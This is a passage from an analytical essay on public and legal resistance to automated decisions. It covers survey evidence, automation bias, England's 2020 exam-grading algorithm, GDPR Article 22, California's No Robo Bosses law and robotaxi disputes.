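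The count of off-limits occupations depends on the number of raters in another way. If an occupation's ratings average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the confidence interval with 25 raters extends about 0.6 either side. That includes the midpoint, so the occupation counts as morally ambivalent. With 250 raters the interval extends only about 0.2 either side, which excludes the midpoint, so the same occupation counts as off limits. A larger survey would therefore probably find more than 12% of occupations off limits, and would also find more that are clearly permissible.

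The highest and lowest scores are easier to trust. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on an economics blog, lists them. Clergy scored highest, at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64) and the officials who hear administrative cases (5.62). File clerks scored lowest, at 2.17. Athletes scored 5.52, presumably because a machine that runs faster than a person defeats the purpose of a race. The list therefore mixes objections to machines making decisions with objections to machines providing care or competing in sport. The hearing officers are the clearest case of delegating decisions to a machine, because they decide disputes that people bring against government agencies.

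A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that people would refuse all help from AI. Zheng et al. (2026) argue in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* that religious people may be more open to asking AI for moral advice because they are used to consulting clergy and scripture. A believer could ask a chatbot for advice and still be appalled by one preaching a sermon.

An occupation is perhaps too large a unit for studying resistance to AI. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of AI and found that they accepted it for some tasks but not others. One lecturer would let it supply the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because then it "wouldn't be my contribution". Friis and Riley also count every occupation once, whether it employs a few thousand people or a million, so 12% of occupations could be a much larger or smaller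 share of jobs. The occupations where they found resistance tend to pay more and to employ more white and female workers, so if public resistance does protect jobs, they generally won't be those of the lowest-paid workers.

### Opponents whom proof would not move

In a preprint called *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, companionship and legal work. Opponents were a minority for every use, ranging from 6% to 44%. Most of them gave answers that psychologists associate with moral conviction. They said that no benefit would change their view, that a small amount of the activity was as wrong as a large amount, and that it was wrong everywhere. An earlier version of the preprint found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in only three of the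 four uses it covered.

People who objected strongly to one use of AI also tended to object strongly to the others, so consistently that a single underlying score described their attitudes best. When they explained their objections, they usually gave practical reasons. Such reasons may be an unreliable way to classify resistance, because someone who complains that AI makes mistakes may have rejected it on other grounds. In that case, a more accurate AI would lead them to change their stated reason but not their decision.

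The researchers then tested whether the attitude predicted behaviour. They returned to earlier participants, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. Each increase of one standard deviation in a person's earlier moralization score was associated with 42% less AI use. Because the attitude was measured first, using AI in the task cannot have produced it, but something else, such as unfamiliarity with AI, could have produced both the attitude and the lower use.

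These results are compatible with Friis and Riley's finding that most resistance gives way once AI is good enough, because the two studies count different things. Suppose that 100 people judge an occupation, and that 40 want to automate it today while 60 are opposed. Of the 60, 35 would never accept a machine and 25 would accept a better one. When the better machine arrives, support rises to 65. Friis and Riley would count this as an occupation where better performance won majority support. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues would question the 60 opponents and find that most would never accept a machine.

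The claim that there is a single underlying attitude is also consistent with the large gap in repugnance scores between clergy and file clerks, because the claim is about how people differ and the scores compare jobs. Nearly everyone can find a robot priest worse than a robot clerk, even if some people mind both far more than others do.

The remaining disagreement is about which figure to use to predict events. Counting majorities works well if companies and legislators follow the average voter, but it misses the 35 people in the example, who might join a campaign, sue or strike while the other 65 are indifferent. Still, in some uses of AI the determined opponents are very few. If 6% of the public is opposed, "most" of them could be as little as 3% of the public. If 44% is opposed, "most" would be at least 22%, which is enough to trouble a government.

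None of this shows that moral opponents are irrational. The preprint largely treats their concerns as something to address so that society can benefit from AI. But a person who thinks a judge should have to face the defendant is not mistaken about accuracy. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that refusing AI on principle could be reasonable and asks whether it is.

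### What "better and cheaper" can predict

Friis and Riley's hypothetical AI is a good way to identify people who say they are waiting for AI to improve, and to rank occupations by how much improvement would increase acceptance. The public is unlikely to accept automated clergy before automated file clerks.

It is much weaker as a forecast of how many people will accept AI in practice. Respondents had to assume that the AI outperforms humans. Outside a survey, companies have to persuade people of this, and the evidence will come mixed with errors, lawsuits and advertising. Dietvorst's participants had proof that the model was better, and many still abandoned it after watching it fail, whereas the survey respondents never saw the imaginary AI fail. Respondents also rated each job under both descriptions, which may have encouraged some to change their answer simply because the researchers had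 changed the description.

Putting "better" and "cheaper" into the same question creates another problem, because one can increase support for AI while the other reduces it. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), participants judged whether developers should build various AI systems and then said what would change their minds. They mentioned how well the system worked most often, in 53.3% of answers, which supports the idea that performance matters a great deal. But one participant who favoured an AI primary-school teacher would have turned against it if schools used it to replace teachers and save money, so for that person "much lower cost" is a reason to refuse. Another would have stopped supporting an AI lifestyle coach if it harmed even one person, a standard that no human coach could guarantee to meet.

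People's answers also depend on the alternatives they are offered. Hardly anyone in the Quinnipiac University Poll chose to have the more accurate AI read medical scans alone, because they could have a human as well. Friis and Riley's respondents rated full automation separately from AI assistance, so they could find automation acceptable and still prefer a person working with AI. Majorities supported automating 58% of occupations, but they might not choose automation if offered both.

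Claims that nothing would change one's mind also deserve some suspicion. People give up nothing by making them, and some who do have probably just refused to believe the premise. The grading task is better evidence because refusing AI there meant giving up an advantage. But that sacrifice was small, and it does not show what the same people would do if refusing meant losing a job or waiting six months for a doctor.

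### Trusting the machine too much

People can also make the opposite error, called automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. They may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Too much or too little trust in a machine can kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

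The researchers compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, tested in 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, tested in nine countries in 2022 for an earlier survey. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers deliberately made some recommendations wrong.

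In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public followed a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of all trials, including those where the AI was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Among trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but they cannot prove it because the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, and they took the test after three more years of public experience with AI. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to chance with two possible answers. People who can't do a task have some reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this, but probably not all.

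The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The public barely distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group, so this experiment found little sign of the general dislike of algorithms that Dietvorst described, or of the preference for them that Logg described.

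Both groups reportedly rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. The public rejected correct AI recommendations in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. These figures need caution because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, although the researchers say they looked for cases where it contradicted the participant's first answer. Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would come to about 524 trials, and the results cover 516. Anyone who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The evidence that cadets follow bad advice less often is considerably firmer than the evidence that people reject nearly half of good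 advice.

Better machines may make this second error more common. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more over-reliance errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A loan officer who has watched the software get 500 cases right has little reason to study the next one closely. As machines improve, they could therefore reduce people's performance-based resistance and also weaken those same people's habit of checking, which makes a human's final say worth having.

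## Exam grades in England and the laws that require a human decision

England abandoned a national system of automated grading in August 2020, four days after it produced its first A-level results. Most English university applicants take A-levels at 18, and a single grade can decide whether an applicant gets a place. The government had cancelled that summer's exams in March because of COVID-19 and promised pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to find a way to estimate those grades.

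Ofqual did not want to rely on teachers' predictions alone. According to its report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), schools sent in a grade for every pupil in every subject, and the grades were generous. They would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. That isn't dishonest, but every year some pupils have a bad day. A school that allowed for this would have put its pupils at a disadvantage to those at more optimistic schools.

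### How the model graded a class

Teachers also ranked their pupils in each subject. Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the grades, because people tend to be better at comparing pupils than at judging each one's level. The model then graded a class in three steps:

1. It took the school's results in the subject over recent years.
2. It adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous pupils had.
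3. It handed out the resulting set of grades in the teachers' rank order, best grade first.

This example uses a physics class of ten and ignores, for now, the special treatment of small classes. In past years, out of every ten pupils at the school, one got an A*, two got an A, three a B, three a C and one a D. This year's pupils did slightly better in their earlier exams, so the model changes one of the Cs to a B.

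| Rank | Teacher's grade | Model's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A* | A* |
| 2 | A | A |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A | B |
| 5 | A | B |
| 6 | B | B |
| 7 | B | B |
| 8 | B | C |
| 9 | C | C |
| 10 | C | D |

Four of the ten drop a grade. The teacher's grades have no effect on the outcome, so the last column would be the same even if she had predicted ten A*s. The tenth pupil gets a D because one in ten of the school's earlier pupils did. He may be better than any earlier pupil who came last in that class, but the model cannot account for this.

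The software decided the grades using information from teachers, whereas most arguments about delegation concern a person who decides using information from software.

Statistical models cannot reliably predict the results of a handful of pupils, so Ofqual's model gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting both current and past entries. Those grades were generous, so pupils in small classes tended to benefit, and private schools have more small classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges, which often teach large groups. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias, but its analysis compared demographic and socio-economic groups rather than types of school.

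Before using the model, Ofqual tested it on the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it placed more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their actual result. This excluded schools with fewer than ten entries. A one-grade error still matters to a pupil who needs an A to study medicine and gets a B. The test also assumed that teachers had ranked pupils correctly, so mistakes in the ranking would have made the grades pupils were later given less accurate.

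Ofqual had already answered some of this criticism by pointing out that ordinary marking is unreliable too. The model was roughly as likely to produce exactly the right grade as an examiner was to agree with the senior examiner. The comparison is fair for averages, but an examiner who misjudges an essay has at least read it, and the pupil can ask someone else to reread it. Pupils whom the model marked down could not ask for this because they had no exam script to reread.

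The tests also showed that the model tended to keep schools' results close to those of earlier years. In English language GCSE, an exam taken at 16, schools' actual results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model's predictions did. Ofqual considered this a strength because it suggested that the model would not widen gaps between groups. But pupils at a quickly improving school would probably get lower grades than they deserved, because the model would keep their grades close to those of earlier pupils.

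### Four days in August

When pupils received their results on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' predictions, nearly all by one grade. National results were slightly better than in 2019, with the share at A or above up by 2.4 percentage points, but this did not help pupils who had lost university places. Schools could now tell pupils what their teachers had predicted, so each pupil could compare the algorithm's grade with a specific human judgement.

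Students demonstrated outside the Department for Education in London and chanted against the algorithm. Members of the governing party also complained. Scotland had already dropped a similar system on 11 August, which made it harder to argue that England had no alternative. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, backed an 18-year-old student, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, who threatened to take Ofqual to court. He argued that Ofqual was grading schools when the law required it to assess pupils, and that the model breached data protection law. The Good Law Project, another campaign group, prepared a separate challenge. No court ruled on either challenge, because the government dropped the algorithm on 17 August.

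Pupils then received the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The model had raised about 2% of grades, and those pupils kept the higher grade, so the government did not reject automated grading on principle. Nobody had to choose between a fair process and a better grade, which makes it hard to say how many protesters objected to a machine making the decision and how many objected to the grades it gave. Some of their arguments were clearly about principle, such as the objection that even a more accurate model would judge pupils by the results of earlier pupils at their school.

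The reversal caused the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to avoid. About 25% of A-level entries received an A or A* in 2019, about 38% in 2020, and about 45% in 2021, when there were again no exams and teachers set the grades without a model to limit the results. Exams returned in 2022, and by 2023 the share was back to about 27%. Pupils who took A-levels in 2023 therefore faced much tougher grading than people two years older, with whom they may now compete for jobs. Pupils with cautious teachers were also at a disadvantage to those with optimistic ones. The people affected in these ways were harder to identify than the pupils the model had marked down, and they did not protest at the ministry.

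### What counts as an automated decision in Europe

The data protection argument against Ofqual relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, which still applied in Britain in 2020. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan would normally count. The article allows exceptions where the automated decision is necessary for a contract, where the person explicitly consents, or where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

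The word "solely" causes difficulty. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes a long-standing concern that if any human contribution takes a decision outside the article, a company can avoid it by having someone press a button. Ofqual told the British data protection regulator that its grading was not automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part. Yet the teachers had only supplied a ranking, and nobody had judged whether the tenth pupil in the class deserved a D.

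European data protection authorities had tried to close this gap in their guidelines. Human review exempts a decision from Article 22 only if the review is meaningful, which requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case. After a lender turned down OQ's loan application, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the credit score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

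The court nevertheless treated the score itself as the decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' warning that counting only the bank's refusal would create a "lacuna in legal protection". The bank would owe the applicant an explanation but might not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, while SCHUFA would know but would not have to explain it to her. Verfassungsblog explains that the ruling requires the agency that produces the score to provide meaningful information about the logic behind it.

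The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, an article by the law firm Bristows. The rule therefore applies even if the applicant doesn't object, which matters because many people never learn that software turned them down. The ruling did not end credit scoring, however. Michalsons, another law firm, notes that the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to settle whether a German exemption allowed it.

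The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses the problem through the design of the software. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many that companies and public bodies use for hiring, credit scoring and grading students. Providers must build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act also requires that these people be able to stay aware of automation bias. But it does not require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, so a bank could still let the software refuse loans while staff oversee it.

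These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that came into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. These systems can therefore spread for another 16 months or more before the oversight duty applies to them.

### From a veto to a law in California

California's legislature first passed a "No Robo Bosses Act" in September 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, SB 7, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline anyone. According to the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), an analysis of the bill, employers would also have had to notify all workers whom such a system would foreseeably affect.

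Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. He agreed that these systems could harm workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed barring employers from basing decisions about workers mainly on customer ratings, because they could use ratings to reward good workers. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that Newsom first wanted to see how forthcoming privacy regulations worked, and that McNerney promised a new bill.

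The unions tried again in February 2026 with SB 947. The Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial* (2026) describes a news conference near the state Capitol where union leaders from several states warned Newsom that inaction could hurt his presidential ambitions. Nurses, teachers, firefighters and digital rights groups supported the bill. Its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, Uber, Lyft, hospitals and farmers, along with associations of cities, counties and school administrators. The bill also covered these public bodies as employers.

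*SB 947* (2026), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarizes both sides' arguments. Business groups predicted high costs and lawsuits over small missteps, and said the bill would discourage tools that could reduce human bias. Supporters cited a survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and layoffs, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. That would be about 12% of all managers, though such a survey is a weak basis for a precise figure.

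McNerney had already made concessions to answer the veto. The new bill no longer required employers to warn workers or job applicants before using a system, and it allowed decisions based mainly on customer ratings. By June it had also lost workers' right to sue on their own behalf. It became weaker still over the summer, as a comparison of the committee's account with the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) and the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) makes clear:

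| | Bill in June 2026 | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| What the human reviewer does | Investigates independently | Corroborates the decision, possibly from the data the system used |
| What the worker can get | A copy of 12 months of their data | A description of their data |
| Predicting workers' behaviour to make decisions about them | Banned | No general ban |
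| State Labor Commissioner | Must enforce the law | May enforce the law |

The Assembly passed this version by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), McNerney's office described it as the first such law in the nation.

Leaving out contractors was probably the largest concession. App-based drivers and couriers are among the people most likely to lose their income because software closes their account, and the June bill had explicitly covered such "deactivation".

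The law also leaves employers free to replace people with AI, even a whole office of them, though a company may not let software alone choose which worker to dismiss. The unions wanted 90 days' notice of layoffs caused by AI, but National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) reports that the companion law only adds details to notices that employers already had to give.

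### How an employer could satisfy the California law

The law forbids employers to rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the output. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it.

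National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads time cards and identifies an employee as a chronic absentee. A reviewer opens her personnel file, sees that she was on legally protected leave, and stops the dismissal. The law should work this way, but it also lets the reviewer corroborate the decision from the data that the system used. A reviewer who looks only at the time cards will find the absences and confirm the mistake. The independent investigation in the June bill would have made such a review much harder to defend.

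An employer might also claim that it never relied "primarily" on the software. The statute doesn't define the word, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). A manager could say that the score was one of several considerations, and the employer would then not have to corroborate it or notify the worker. The law partly guards against this. Once someone proves that the employer used a system, the employer has to show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But someone has to bring the case first, and a worker who received no notice may not suspect that they have one.

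The basic civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes an hour of a personnel officer's time and costs $50, then considering only that penalty, skipping the review saves money unless the chance of paying is above one in ten. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which would change the calculation for a large employer with many cases. National Law Review's *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions* (2026) notes that workers can sue for penalties on the state's behalf under a separate law, but can't recover their lost wages.

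### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Even an employer that follows the rules may end up with a reviewer who agrees with everything. In Poland, for example, job centres from 2014 used a questionnaire and a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

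A low rate of changes does not prove that reviewers are careless, since an excellent system would need few changes. The rate is informative only when compared with the number of mistakes. Suppose software recommends 1,000 dismissals and is wrong about 50 of them. A reviewer who overturns one in 100 overturns ten. Even if all ten reversals are correct, 40 people lose their jobs by mistake despite the human review.

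The time spent on each case can be more revealing. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 on a system at Cigna, a health insurer, which identified claims for doctors to refuse. Over two months the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, which is too short to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped it pay doctors faster.

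Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against relying on human review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 40 such policies and concludes that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Green told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

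Green also objects that a useless reviewer can be worse than none. An agency that might otherwise hesitate to buy a faulty system can buy it once the rules require a human check. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can both blame the reviewer. Before an agency uses a system, Green would therefore require it to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process.

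Defenders of human review reply that the failures come from bad working conditions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, supports them with a study of a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused the county's software to display some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, refused claims in batches without opening the files, according to ProPublica.

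Courts can also reject token human review. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found this review little more than symbolic and applied Article 22. The drivers had a protection that California's gig workers still lack, though using it took years of litigation.

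The evidence from Pennsylvania counters the claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all. It is weaker evidence against Green's practical proposal, because success in one office doesn't show that review will work in a warehouse or a bank. An employer could find out by adding cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. The California law doesn't require such a test, and it sets no minimum review time or maximum number of cases per reviewer. Each of these requirements would cost money, and an employer that pays for an hour of careful work on every case loses part of what it hoped to save by automating.

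### Stopped in England, steered elsewhere

The students stopped the exam model, and no English government has used it since. Ministers accepted two years of severe grade inflation rather than try again. Statistics still influence grades, because in an ordinary year exam boards use pupils' earlier results to help decide how many marks earn an A. But pupils still sit an exam, and nobody receives a D only because an earlier pupil at their school got one.

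The students had unusual advantages in challenging their grades. The model harmed tens of thousands of people across the country on the same morning, and each could compare its grade with a teacher's. Ministers could reverse the decision over a weekend because schools had already submitted the teachers' grades in June, and the resulting problems fell mostly on universities and later pupils. Workers dismissed by an employer's software usually lack these advantages. They lose their jobs on different days, may not know that software was involved, and have no human assessment to compare with its decision.

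Unions and lawmakers have so far steered the use of automated decisions without stopping it. Article 22 made SCHUFA answerable for its scores but did not end them, and California will let employers keep using automated systems if a person corroborates the result. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), nine in ten US managers reported at least one such tool at their company, so a law requiring firms to give them up would have had little chance. Most Americans want a legal right to deal with a real person, but whether the California law gives workers more than a formal sign-off will depend on what reviewers do after July 2027.

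Lawmakers can also weaken such rules later. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but Parliament relaxed it in a 2025 act. Companies and public bodies may now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect a person, provided that they tell her and let her ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

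## Robotaxis: protest in some cities, growth in others

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Software alone decides when to brake, turn or give way, though remote staff can sometimes guide a car that gets stuck. Passengers choose for each ride whether to accept this, whereas English pupils could not opt out of the exam model. Other people on the street have no such choice. An ambulance crew has to get past a stalled robotaxi, and taxi drivers may lose work to robotaxis.

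### San Francisco in 2023

By 2023 two companies were running driverless cars in San Francisco: Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The city could not refuse them because California licenses robotaxis at the state level. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for the vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues permits for the passenger service.

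On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Both companies could already offer free driverless rides at any time (CPUC, 2023), and Cruise could already charge at night in parts of the city. But fares gave them a commercial reason to put many more cars on the road.

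City officials objected mainly to driverless cars obstructing emergency crews. In the city's request for a rehearing (SFCTA, 2023), they said the cars had driven over fire hoses, interfered at emergency scenes and otherwise impeded first responders more than 50 times by 7 August. The commission set no conditions to prevent this. Commissioner John Reynolds conceded that "we do not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers.

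Activists from Safe Street Rebel, a group that wants fewer cars of any kind in the city, found that putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet made it stop until somebody took the cone off. The trick spread widely online that summer, though each cone disabled only one car, and only briefly.

This opposition delayed the decision. According to ABC7 News' *Cruise, Waymo get green light to give paid rides 24/7*, the vote had looked certain in May, but the commission postponed it twice while it sought better data on stalled cars. *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (Ionescu, 2023) reports that the commission then heard six and a half hours of public comment and approved the service anyway. The city unsuccessfully asked the commission to suspend both approvals.

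On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet. The DMV said Cruise at first withheld the part of the video that showed the dragging, Smart Cities Dive reported. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and the withheld footage, according to KQED. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

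Months of protest had delayed a vote by less than a summer, but a collision and a withheld video took Cruise off the streets in 22 days. The protests may have made the DMV quicker to act, since the 50 earlier incidents were on record. But the DMV's stated reasons concerned the collision and what Cruise did afterwards. Waymo, which the same protesters had opposed, kept its permits.

### Waymo without its rival

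By autumn 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas and completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* puts the fleet at about 4,000 cars, which works out to roughly 18 paid rides per car per day. It also cites a report, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo planned to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. According to Bloomberg estimates cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026), the San Francisco area, where the best-known protests took place, has more than 1,200 cars, the most of any area and about three-tenths of the fleet.

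Waymo's main argument for expanding is safety. In a study published in 2025, its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates of how often human drivers crash in the same cities. They took the human rates from police reports, then adjusted them for unreported crashes and for the streets where Waymo drives most. The robotaxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. The study covered too few miles to show whether they also prevent deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would average only 0.7 deaths over the distance studied.

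Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport chief, has long questioned the companies' safety reports, according to Mass Transit, a trade magazine. He argues that robotaxis add to traffic because they sometimes drive around empty, and that more traffic leads to more crashes even when robotaxis don't cause them. Crash rates per mile wouldn't reflect this effect, and they don't include delays to ambulances when a robotaxi blocks the road. In December 2025, a power cut turned off San Francisco's traffic lights and hundreds of Waymos stopped in intersections. In July 2026, the federal road safety regulator noted a pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and first responders.

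A crowd burned a robotaxi in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, and people burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids. The Los Angeles fires are poor evidence of what people think about robotaxis, since the protests had nothing to do with driving.

California responded to the complaint about emergency crews with SB 1246, which Governor Newsom signed in 2026. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that the law will let local authorities penalise a company only if its car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. Companies must also provide local technicians who can come to the scene, and any remote drivers must work in the United States and hold American licences. These rules take effect in July 2028, almost five years after San Francisco warned the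 commission.

Cities still cannot veto robotaxis. The state approved Waymo's San Diego service, which opened in September 2026, over a formal protest from the local transit agency. KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) reports that the council responded with a resolution asking the state for more local control and asking the airport to ban the cars. San Francisco's government, meanwhile, has become more favorable to robotaxis. Mayor Daniel Lurie welcomed them to Market Street as part of his plan to revive downtown, according to the City of San Francisco.

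### Opponents with the law on their side

In New York and Massachusetts, robotaxi companies need a change in state law before they can carry passengers without a driver. Opponents there only have to block that change, which is much easier than removing a service that already has customers.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed letting cities outside New York City opt into driverless pilots, with a $1 million fee for each company, but dropped the plan in February 2026. Streetsblog Empire State's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* attributes her decision to opposition from an alliance of unions, road safety advocates and the Uber-backed Independent Drivers Guild. But Uber also offers Waymo's cars to passengers in Austin and Atlanta. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) also names the mayor and the taxi lobby as opponents in New York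 City. Two legislators have introduced a bill to ban robotaxis. For now, companies may test cars in New York City and Buffalo only with a person monitoring the driving.

The alliance may have won partly because Waymo lobbied only modestly. It spent $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (2026). Uber and a group it backs reported spending $13.8 million in the same period, and they got the insurance law they wanted. The unions will probably have to defeat Waymo again, because it has since funded a new campaign group, A Better Road Forward, whose advisers include a former speaker of the City Council and a former head of the state's motor vehicle department.

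Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey's administration had planned to legalise driverless ride services through a provision in an economic development bill. The provision was removed in spring 2026, after union leaders met her economic development secretary. The unions included the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. The public learned of the removal only in late November, from a Boston Globe report summarised in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). Driverless service remains illegal in the state, though other bills to allow it are pending.

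Members of the Teamsters and other unions gathered outside City Hall in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before a council hearing, many with signs that read "Say no to Waymo". Prisell Polanco, a rideshare driver, said that AI should be used to help people do their jobs better, "not to replace us". Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026) also quotes the city's disability coordinator, Rachel Tanenhaus, who called the cars a key to independence for people whose disabilities affect their driving. Some rideshare drivers discriminate against disabled passengers, so people who are not technology enthusiasts also lose something when a city refuses robotaxis.

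The drivers' objection is neither clearly performance-based nor clearly principle-based. Polanco didn't claim that only humans may drive, but a better robotaxi wouldn't win him over, because it would threaten his income more. Many passengers share the worry about jobs. In a University of California San Diego analysis of 4,631 survey responses, about 85% expected driverless cars to cause job losses. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that people with more education and income were more willing to ride in driverless cars and also more likely to expect harm to jobs and equality. Someone can therefore like riding in robotaxis and still support the drivers' union.

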